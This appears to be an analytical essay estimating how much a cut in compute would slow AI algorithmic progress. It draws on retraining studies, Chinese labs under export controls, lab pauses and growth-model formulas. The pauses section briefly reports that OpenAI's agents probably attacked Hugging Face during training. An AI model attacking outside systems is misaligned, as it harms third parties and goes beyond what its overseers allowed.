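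Barnett also left out post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or teach it to reason. When the paper appeared in July 2025, post-training generally used much less compute than pretraining, so Barnett suggests that post-training innovations may have needed less compute to develop. But he warns that this may change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

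### A small project in a large industry

The paper is somewhat inconsistent about what a cap would limit. The policy Barnett describes would give each researcher or company a compute budget for a period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. But the calculation compares the cap with the total compute used for one paper, as though every project had its own budget. Under the monthly budget, a company could repeat all the Transformer experiments 25 times a month but would need ten years to run the experiments behind DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the model.

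A per-project cap doesn't reduce the industry's total compute. At the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges, a project using as much compute as GPT-2's training would cost about $5,000, so OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute budget would have paid for a million of them. OpenAI could never have staffed a million projects, but it could have tried far more small ideas than any lab does now. Under an industry-wide compute cut, each project could be as large as before, but there would be fewer of them. Barnett's count therefore can't yield a compute elasticity or a slowdown factor. Either would require an estimate of how many innovations the industry would still find, and how soon, if it could run a tenth as many experiments.

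The same problem weakens Barnett's argument that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries because those countries already have enough hardware for current innovations. They do have enough for any single innovation on the list, since even multi-token prediction would cost at most a couple of million dollars at Denain and Wu's rates. But the controls mainly reduce the total number of experiments a country's labs can run, including the failures and large tests that the list leaves out.

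Barnett's argument is stronger when applied to a government that wants to restrain AI. It requires only that many useful discoveries might fit under a compute cap, since a regulator has to worry about what a determined group could still find. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes a limit on training compute combined with restrictions on research that raises general AI capabilities. Barnett expects that without some limits on research, a training cap would restrain AI for at most a few months, because better methods would let developers reach dangerous capabilities while staying under the cap. That forecast uses published estimates of software progress between 3× and 60× a year, all from a period when the leading labs' compute was growing quickly.

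## Retraining old and new algorithms at a fixed scale

Barnett counted innovations but did not measure how much each would help a lab with few chips. Researchers can measure this directly because old training methods can still be run. They train models with an older and a newer method at several levels of compute and measure the compute-equivalent gain at each level. If a method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in frontier ones, an industry with less compute would have benefited from it just as much.

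Researchers usually judge a model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable, but they can estimate the unavoidable loss and subtract it.

### Two scaling curves

As compute grows, the avoidable loss tends to fall along a scaling curve, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Suppose an old and a new method do equally well at 10^15 FLOP. From there, the new method halves the avoidable loss each time compute grows 1,000-fold, while the old method needs 10,000-fold growth to halve it.

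| Avoidable loss | Compute with the new method | Compute with the old method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^15 FLOP | 10^15 FLOP | 1 |
| 2 | 10^18 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP | 10 |
| 1 | 10^21 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 |

The lines for the old and new methods start together and spread apart as compute grows. A researcher limited to runs of 10^15 FLOP would see no reason to switch, although the new method would cut a frontier lab's compute needs by 99.9%. Other innovations shift the line without changing its slope, for instance by halving the compute needed at every scale. An experimenter can't distinguish these cases from a single pair of small runs, so they have to train at several scales and compare the slopes.

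### From LSTMs to Transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, applies this method to language models. The team wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They began with ablations, in which researchers revert one component of a model to an older version and measure how much worse the model gets. On a Transformer with about 3.6 million parameters, they tested components such as the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) and the way the model encodes the order of words. Every gain was below 4×, and most were below 1.5×. The gains also overlapped. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), the separate gains from updating a 2017-style Transformer to a modern one multiply to 3.5×, but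 making all the changes together gave only 1.3×.

The switch to the Transformer itself mattered more. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. At the loss a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the modern Transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM. Even after including other papers' estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of only about 60× at that scale.

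They then trained both architectures at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers. At a lower loss, which Forethought estimates takes about 10^17 FLOP to reach, the gap had grown to 26× (Forethought gives 28×). Extending the fitted lines to the compute used for notable models in 2017 gives a gap of 91×. The lines for old and modern Transformers were nearly parallel, so the post-2017 improvements the team tested save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

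The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identified came from the 2022 Chinchilla research. Two years earlier, a study led by Jared Kaplan had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the dataset 1.9 times larger, while the Chinchilla formula that Gundlach's team uses makes the model 2.8 times larger and the dataset 3.5 times larger.

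This gain was calculated rather than measured by training models. The calculation assumes that the published Chinchilla formula for loss is correct and estimates how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. Switching to Chinchilla saves almost nothing at 10^18 FLOP, but the estimated gain is 1.2× at 10^20, 3.4× at 10^22 and about 7× at 10^23. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

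| Change | Training compute | Gain | How the team got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer | about 10^15 FLOP | 6.28× | measured |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | about 10^17 FLOP | 26× | measured |
| LSTM to Transformer | notable models of 2017 | 91× | extrapolated |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (2023) | 3.7× | calculated from a published formula |
| Everything, relative to an LSTM | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (2023) | 6,930× | extrapolated, with one estimate from other papers |
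| Everything, relative to an LSTM | trend for 2025 | 21,400× | extrapolated, with one estimate from other papers |

Judging by the sizes of the models and datasets, the largest training runs used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 rely on lines extended about 65,000-fold beyond the data. Over that distance, a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the total. The LSTM's slope is less certain than the Transformer's because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while few have tried to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Their LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9 when they turned off dropout, a technique that older LSTMs used to avoid memorising small datasets.

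A revised version of the paper shows how sensitive the extrapolated total is. It uses LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million before. The measured gains of 7.9× and 29× are close to the originals, but the extrapolated total for 2023 falls by half, to 3,360×. The main finding holds, since scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, compared with 89% before.

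### If training runs had stayed small

The same curves give an estimate of how much software would have improved with fixed compute. At 10^18 FLOP, the total gain is 155×, compared with 21,400× with the actual growth in compute. Forethought converts these totals into doubling times of about 13 months and 7 months, and concludes that holding compute fixed would have roughly halved the speed of progress.

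Those doubling times assume that both gains occurred between 2017 and 2025. But Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), says the 155× covers 2012 to 2023, which makes it 1.58× a year, or a doubling every 18 months. The matching figure for the actual path is 6,930×, a doubling about every 10 months. The confusion is understandable, because every gain is relative to an LSTM, which developers could have built in 2012 and were still using in 2017. On the matching dates, progress at fixed compute was about 57% as fast, so Forethought's "roughly half" is still a fair summary. (One passage of the original paper puts the gain at 10^18 FLOP at only 20×, which can't be right if the Transformer alone gave 26× in smaller runs.)

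Holding training compute at 10^18 FLOP restricts it far more than a tenfold cut would, because by 2023 the training compute trend for notable models was 13,000 times higher. Between those two levels, the total gain rises from 155× to 6,930×, or about 2.5 times for each tenfold increase in compute. If the industry had always had a tenth of the actual training compute but the same ideas on the same dates, its software gain by 2023 would have been about 2,750× instead of 6,930×, an improvement of about 2.05× a year instead of 2.23×.

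The industry's effective compute would have been 25 times lower, with a factor of 10 from smaller training runs and a factor of 2.5 from methods working less well in them. With training compute growing 4.2× a year, as in the original paper, making up this shortfall would take about 1.4 years. It would take about a year if the methods worked equally well at every scale. Neither estimate includes the research that the industry could not have done without its chips, which may be the larger loss.

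Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers train the same modern model with more compute each year, its gain over an LSTM grows 63% a year without any new ideas. If compute stopped growing, so would this gain, and measured software progress would slow even if researchers kept making discoveries at the old rate.

The 63% figure depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is an ordinary Transformer instead of an LSTM, the same series of models shows no software progress, because the models' advantage over the baseline stays at 2×. The baseline affects how much credit goes to software rather than chips, but it doesn't change when a capability arrives. This is another reason to express the effect of less compute as a delay.

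It also affects forecasts that treat past software progress as the output of research. Ho and Whitfill estimated returns to research of 0.96 by assuming that software improved 3× a year. If research would have produced only 57% of that growth at fixed compute, the returns would be about 0.55. The 57% comes from a longer period and much smaller models, so 0.55 is a rough estimate, but the correction makes a software intelligence explosion less likely.

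### What the results mean for a compute cap

Barnett's forecast for a training cap relied on estimates of software progress from years when training runs kept growing. Forethought argues that such estimates overstate what developers could achieve under a cap. If software efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years, compared with five years at 1.58×.

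Most of that 1.58× comes from the Transformer, which developers have already adopted. Gundlach says the paper's experiments predict a gain of only 2.85× between 2019 and 2023 at this scale, or 1.3× a year. At that pace, a tenfold gain would take almost nine years. But results at 10^18 FLOP may not be a good guide to progress under a cap near today's frontier. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute lets researchers usefully try a new set of methods. If so, an industry whose compute stops growing now may still have many unexplored methods at its present scale, and could progress faster than at 10^18 FLOP.

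### Tests on a 165-million-parameter model

A team at the University of Chicago's XLab, including Jack Sanderson and Henry Josephson, ran a smaller study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They traced which methods appeared in successive versions of model families such as GPT and LLaMA. They called a method compute-dependent if it helped only in large models, and compute-independent if it also helped in small ones. They then tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 reduced from 1.5 billion parameters to about 165 million.

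Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5×. These were layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, rotary embeddings, which encode word order, and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. Multi-query attention, which the team considered compute-dependent, gave essentially no gain (about 1×). For the Transformer, the team used estimates of 10–50× from other papers.

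Writing for Epoch AI, Josephson says that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That share is hard to reconcile with the team's own numbers, which are a 10–50× gain from compute-dependent advances and a 3.5× gain from the rest. Gains multiply, so a fair comparison uses logarithms, and on that basis the compute-dependent share is 65–76%.

The experiments are also weak evidence about scale, because the team trained at only one size. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the Epoch AI article pointed out that multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent method the team tested, and that it isn't supposed to reduce the loss. It is meant to make a finished model run more efficiently, which the experiments did not measure. By contrast, the 3.5× may include a gain from FlashAttention, which Gundlach and colleagues note saves time and energy but not operations.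 That would be a different kind of gain from the ones in their study.

The team did show that some useful methods work in a model far smaller than those at the frontier. Josephson accepts that progress could continue on fixed hardware, though he expects the gains to be small compared with those from compute-dependent methods. He also thinks labs can find such methods without frontier-sized runs. He thinks experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which are small for a leading lab but would have been very large a few years ago, probably give enough signal to pick out the promising ideas.

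### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how much algorithmic progress depends on scale. They did not test mixture-of-experts models, but assumed a constant gain of 2× based on other papers. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. These estimates can't both be right, since a gain that grows with compute should be smaller at 10^20 FLOP, but both are well above 2×.

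Part of the difference probably comes from how researchers compare the models. For a given amount of compute, the best balance of parameters and data is different for a mixture-of-experts model than for an ordinary one. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that a study understates the gain unless it compares the designs at equal compute, each with its own best balance. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the 2023 total from 6,930× to about 24,000×, slightly more than the 22,000× that the MIT team set out to explain. If the gain is no more than 2× at 10^18 FLOP, progress at fixed compute would then look even slower by comparison.

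All these experiments measure how well a model predicts text, but much of the recent progress in AI has come from using reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for correct answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Forethought knows of no study that measures how this gain changes with scale.

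There are reasons to expect the benefit of reasoning training to grow with scale. Reinforcement learning can only reward success if the model sometimes succeeds, and several papers report that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But a clean experiment would be difficult, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and several other stages, all of which would have to be comparable across scales. Its main benefit is also probably on problems unlike those in training, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure that. Forethought would be surprised if reasoning training did not depend on scale at least somewhat, but it calls the evidence inconclusive.

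The MIT and Chicago teams also held data fixed, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data. Some data methods may even favour small models. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering out low-quality text helps at low compute but hurts once there is enough compute to learn from all the text.

### Ideas that a poorer industry might have found

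Retraining measures how much known ideas help with less compute, but it assumes somebody would still have found them. Some would have been hard to miss, such as the Transformer, which beats an LSTM about sixfold even at 10^15 FLOP. Others, such as multi-token prediction, look useless in small experiments and help only in larger models. Labs would miss more of these if a compute cut shrank experiments more than final training runs.

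The method also leaves out ideas that nobody looked for, such as the small-model methods that Cunningham and colleagues suggest an industry short of chips might have developed. Gundlach says that, among existing improvements, his team chose those that turned out to be most important historically, which favours methods that do well as compute grows.

A public competition suggests what such a search can produce. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, contributors try to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight H100s. Comparing their records with the original GPT-2, Gundlach estimates that efficiency improved 1.61× a year from 2019 to 2026. His team's experiments gave a similar rate of 1.58×, but only that figure includes the switch to Transformers, so the two agree less than they seem to. From 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the competition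 implies a gain of 6.77× and the experiments only 2.85×.

Gundlach attributes part of the difference to tricks that work only at that scale or exploit the rules of the benchmark, and part to innovations that his team may have missed. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that some of the winning methods are unlikely to work in larger models. That limitation doesn't matter to a lab that has to stay small. The speedrun therefore suggests that retraining famous innovations underestimates how much progress is possible with little compute. But the contributors could read about methods that much richer labs had developed, so their progress does not show how fast they would have improved if every lab had been limited to eight chips.

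## Labs with less compute and pauses as natural experiments

Some AI companies have had to work with far less compute than their rivals, and others have temporarily stopped using part of theirs. Their progress under these natural experiments is evidence about whole labs working at realistic scale, whereas contributors to the speedrun choose to work with eight chips.

In a natural experiment, something outside the participants' control divides them into groups almost at random. During the Vietnam War, the United States drafted men by a lottery of birth dates, so economists could estimate how military service affected earnings by comparing men whose birthdays made them eligible for the draft with men whose birthdays did not. In a natural experiment on compute, a lab would have to lose chips for reasons unrelated to its skill. Otherwise, slow progress caused by a weak research team could be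 mistaken for the effect of a shortage. Similar labs would have to keep their chips, to show what would have happened without the loss. The lab with fewer chips would also have to stop learning from the others, to rule out spillovers.

American export controls come closest to a natural experiment. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for national security reasons, not because of the quality of the researchers at DeepSeek, MiniMax or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

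### How much less compute Chinese labs have

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. The gap also shows in individual training runs. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, with each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
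|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Export controls explain only part of this gap. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A company of that size would probably have had far fewer chips than Anthropic even if the US government had allowed unlimited sales. France's Mistral AI isn't subject to these controls, and it also has much less compute than OpenAI.

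Chinese companies also get around the controls. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access to chips in other countries provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If that is right, China is a weaker test of progress with less compute, because its labs still get much of the compute the controls were meant to deny them.

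This evidence also has a selection problem. Outsiders study DeepSeek because it did well with few chips, while labs that had few chips and achieved little attract less attention. Averaging over all Chinese developers would probably make scarce compute look more damaging.

Chinese executives describe a shortage of compute. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that its shortage could get worse over the next two years. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has been less consistent about the consequences. Early in 2026 he suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. But when Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". All three Chinese executives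 have investors to think about, so their statements are weak evidence.

### Why comparing two models misleads

The table doesn't directly show how much scarce compute holds a lab back, because the size of DeepSeek's compute disadvantage depends heavily on which American model it is compared with. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about as well as Grok 4 less than five months later, with 119 times less training compute. GPT-5 scored somewhat higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 with only 16 times as much training compute.

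Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use Grok 4 and GPT-5 to illustrate a similar mistake. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute by their estimate. Someone who took this for a month of software progress would conclude that efficiency improves 5^12 times a year, or about 244 million times. (Epoch AI's later figures put the ratio at 7.6, which would compound to about 36 billion.)

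The fivefold ratio is a difference between two companies that had each been developing their methods for years. Software did not improve fivefold in the month between the releases, and the release dates don't show how long the difference took to develop. Epoch AI also thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. GPT-5's training run may have been small by xAI's standards, but OpenAI developed the model with one of the world's largest research budgets.

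Ho and colleagues avoid the problem in their main estimate. They first measure how capability rises with compute within families of models that share a training recipe, then track the improvement that compute doesn't explain across many frontier models. They estimate software progress at about 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. When they instead looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, their estimates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, depending on the capability level. Even a trend through several models can be badly wrong if the models come from labs that differ in skill.

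### How far behind they are

A lag in months is easier to interpret because it doesn't require an estimate of training compute. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Chinese labs made most of the leading open models in this period, so this figure is a rough proxy for their lag.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no released model was significantly better. This test is generous because the open model counts as level if it wins in just 5% of resampled datasets. If it must have the higher score outright, the average lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The same data could therefore support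 a headline figure of four months or of eight.

Other estimates use different tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills, measured with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more recent result on cyber capabilities, while CAISI tests models in several fields. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate.

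| Estimate by | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields tested | about 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all fields tested | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months |

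The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked level with American models about two months old. CAISI, which fixed its own set of tests in advance and included some that are not public, found it closer to GPT-5, then eight months old. *How far behind are open models?* also concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. But private tests can overstate it, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's model on chips it rented itself.

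### Two explanations for a short lag

Smaller training runs alone would produce a lag of roughly six months. Suppose again that frontier training compute grows 5× a year and software improves 10×, so that effective compute grows 50×. The leaders' effective compute then grows tenfold in about seven months. A lab with equally good software and a tenth of the training compute would stay about seven months behind.

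If that lab had to discover all its software itself, and its research went 2.5 times slower because it could run fewer experiments, it would fall about four months further behind every year, or a year further behind over three years. The lag hasn't grown nearly that fast. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, only slightly less than the later estimate of four. In cyber tasks the gap has even narrowed from the six to ten months seen in models that AISI tested in 2025. So software at the labs with less compute seems to have improved about as fast as everyone else's.

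This could mean that scarce compute hinders research little. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) says Chinese labs have made up for having fewer chips by being more efficient. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts told Osmonbekov that this was not the only explanation for the labs' progress. DeepSeek has produced original methods, including a form of attention that needs less memory and a way to do reinforcement learning with less compute. Epoch AI adds that a small lab can afford to try risky ideas, since a failed run costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI.

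Alternatively, the followers may be progressing by using the leaders' discoveries. An industry-wide compute cut would then slow the followers too, because those discoveries would arrive later.

The lag looks the same in both cases, so it would help to know who makes the important discoveries. Epoch AI points out that Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute. But those companies have other advantages. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, so the richer labs might have made more discoveries even with the same number of chips.

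### How far copying can go

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI argues that copying narrows a compute gap only if it helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot. Published ideas help both, since OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers too, and researchers move between the two kinds of lab in both directions. Copying also takes time. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

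MiniMax and Z.ai spent heavily on experiments, which suggests that copying replaces only part of their research. However, Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took a larger share of R&D compute spending at these two labs than at OpenAI. This could be because copying saves them some experiments, or just because they can't afford as many.

Distillation more clearly favours labs with less compute, because it lets them use models that others paid to train. It doesn't transfer all of the original model's ability. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a set of graduate-level science questions and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. But human judges preferred GPT-5 to its smaller relative GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Even so, Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold compute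 gap. Labs with little compute probably still have to do a lot of reinforcement learning themselves to get good reasoning across many kinds of problem.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would mean a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation recovers about half of this. The 13 months is reasonable if effective compute grows about 13× a year. At 50× a year, a 16-fold gap would take only eight and a half months to cover. The actual lead is 6.5 months, so distillation would have only about two months to explain. If the institute calculated distillation's share by subtracting the actual lead from 13 months, that share also includes any gains from good engineering at the Chinese labs.

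A model's weaknesses can hint at whether its developer distilled other models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest frontier models on cyber tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this weakness to accusations that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. American developers train their public models to refuse many hacking requests, so a lab copying those models may have had few hacking answers to collect. But a lab that had never copied anything would also do badly on these tests if it had put little effort into hacking skills.

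### When chips and copying are cut together

The controls became a clearer natural experiment in late 2026. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in November alone, the US government and American labs moved to block chip smuggling, Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad, and training on American models' outputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months.

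If the lag does grow that much, researchers won't be able to tell from the total how much of the growth comes from missing chips and how much from missing outputs. This is a serious problem for isolating the effect of chips. It matters less for estimating the effect of an industry-wide compute cut, which would take away both chips and better-supplied rivals. Chinese labs that lose both chips and the leaders' outputs are closer to that situation than they were before, although they can still read the leaders' papers and learn from what the leaders have shown to be possible.

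A comparison within China might be cleaner than one between China and the United States. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and will be first in line for the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have less protection. Researchers could measure how fast each group was improving before November 2026 and see whether the smaller labs slow down more afterwards. But the smaller labs are unprofitable and depend on investors who want to see new models. If one of them runs out of money or loses its engineers to Alibaba, it will fall behind for reasons beyond a shortage of experiments.

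### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Pauses at leading labs avoid the problem of studying labs that were poor to begin with, and there were several in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after finding that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider halt to all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

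The labs kept their chips during all of these pauses. A company that stops one kind of training can use the same hardware for pretraining, for experiments on smaller models, or to serve customers, and its staff can analyse old results and prepare the next run. OpenAI's September halt limited these alternatives the most, but it still applied only to the most capable models. A pause therefore shows the effect of restricting how a lab uses its compute rather than the effect of reducing how much it has.

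The August pauses were also too short to show up in the data. On Ho and colleagues' measure, frontier capability rose about 0.55 units a year. A lab that made no progress for two weeks would lose only about 0.02 units, while the ten best models in their data differ by around 0.2. Even much larger changes are hard to detect. In simulations with ordinary levels of noise, their method took two to three months to detect a doubling in the speed of progress, and it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. Most of the harm from missed experiments would appear only in later models, mixed with the effects of everything else the lab had done since.

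Labs also didn't choose their pause dates at random. OpenAI stopped because its models had become capable enough to do damage, so it paused when they were probably improving quickly. Anthropic can't serve as the comparison group, since it was pausing some of its own work in the same period. Both could still learn from Google and from each other.

A longer pause would avoid some of these problems, but its effect would depend on what happened when it ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. A lab might start again where it stopped, so that a six-month pause delays it by six months. Or it might jump to where it would have been, because chips had become cheaper and outside research had continued, so that the pause causes almost no lasting delay. AI Impacts expects something in between. It considers a full recovery unlikely because labs learn from each training run how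 to do the next one, and because better models bring in revenue, researchers and data. The best evidence would be a technology whose main input kept growing until some outside event stopped it, and AI Impacts doubts that a good example exists.

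## Simulating a compute cut with growth models

Forecasters can simulate a compute cut by writing equations for how compute produces software and capability, fitting them to past data, and then lowering compute in the model. The results are only as reliable as the equations, but a simulation can cover a large cut that lasts for years. Past events don't show the effect of such a cut, because no pause or export control has taken most of the chips away from a whole industry.

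A 2026 analysis on LessWrong simulated a tenfold cut in R&D compute at a company whose AI systems are taking over its research. It estimated that progress would be about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the cut came two years before AI could do all of the company's coding, the median estimate was about 5 times slower. The simulation used a modified version of the AI Futures Model, in which a tenfold cut in experiment compute currently reduces research effort by a factor of only about 2.5. The rest of the slowdown comes mainly from the loss of training compute.

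### Training as a flow

The analysis divides R&D compute into experiments, AI research agents and final training runs, and cuts all three tenfold. Training is the hardest to model, because the cut slows the company's new training but leaves its best model intact.

Many models of AI takeoff (the period in which AI goes from automating research to far exceeding human ability) have no variable for this rate. They use the formula

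E = C × S

where E is effective compute, C is all the training compute used so far and S is the quality of software. To simulate a cut, a forecaster has to do something to C. Dividing it by 10 makes the company's capability fall tenfold overnight, as if it had deleted its best model and had to train a new one on a smaller budget. That exaggerates the slowdown.

The forecaster could instead let C grow from its current level at a tenth of the old rate. But in this formula a new algorithm raises the value of all the compute the company has ever used, including training runs that finished years ago. Capability would keep growing at roughly the rate of software progress, so losing the training compute would slow its growth by about half or less. In reality the company has to use compute to train with a new method before its models improve, so this version understates the slowdown.

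The LessWrong analysis avoids both errors by using

dE/dt = T × S

where T is the amount of training computation the company does per year. Each operation counts at the software quality of the day on which the company performs it. A tenfold cut divides T by 10 and leaves E unchanged.

The proportional growth rate of capability is then T × S / E. It falls tenfold at the moment of the cut because S and E have not yet changed. Afterwards, software keeps improving while E grows slowly, so the growth rate partly recovers. In the long run, it depends on how fast the company can improve its software.

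The analysis treats all training as one continuous run. Labs sometimes restart from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the compute, so the analysis probably understates the slowdown somewhat.

### From a 2.5-fold loss to a fivefold slowdown

Consider two companies at the same level of capability. One has frozen its compute, and the other has cut its compute tenfold and then frozen it. Let N be how many times more slowly the second company progresses than the first.

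Both companies have the same E, so their growth rates differ only through T × S. The poorer company has a tenth of the T, so if it is N times slower instead of 10 times slower, its software must be 10/N times as good as the richer company's was at the same capability. If N is 5, for example, its software is twice as good. It needed better software to reach that capability with less training compute.

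But better software is also harder to improve. In the research equation introduced at the start, difficulty rises with software quality to the power β. The poorer company therefore improves its software more slowly for two reasons. Its research effort is lower by a factor r, and its next improvements are harder by a factor of (10/N)^β. With λ equal to 1, this gives

N = r × (10/N)^β

which rearranges to

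N = r^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

So N is a weighted geometric average of the fall in research effort and the fall in compute. If β is close to zero, software never gets much harder to improve, and N is close to r. If β is very large, better software can't make up for lost training, and N is close to 10.

The table applies the formula to several estimates of r from earlier sections. The last one takes the LessWrong estimate for the case where AI does all the research and extends it from a fivefold to a tenfold cut.

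| Fall in research effort (r) | N if β is 0.5 | N if β is 1 | N if β is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (six safety researchers) | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 2.5 (Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustment) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 4.4 (derived from interviews) | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| 6.0 (AI does all the research) | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

This is how an estimate of 2.5 for research can become a slowdown of 5 or 6 in capability. The formula also reduces the effect of disagreements about r. With β at 1, the largest r in the table is 3.5 times the smallest, but the largest N is less than twice the smallest.

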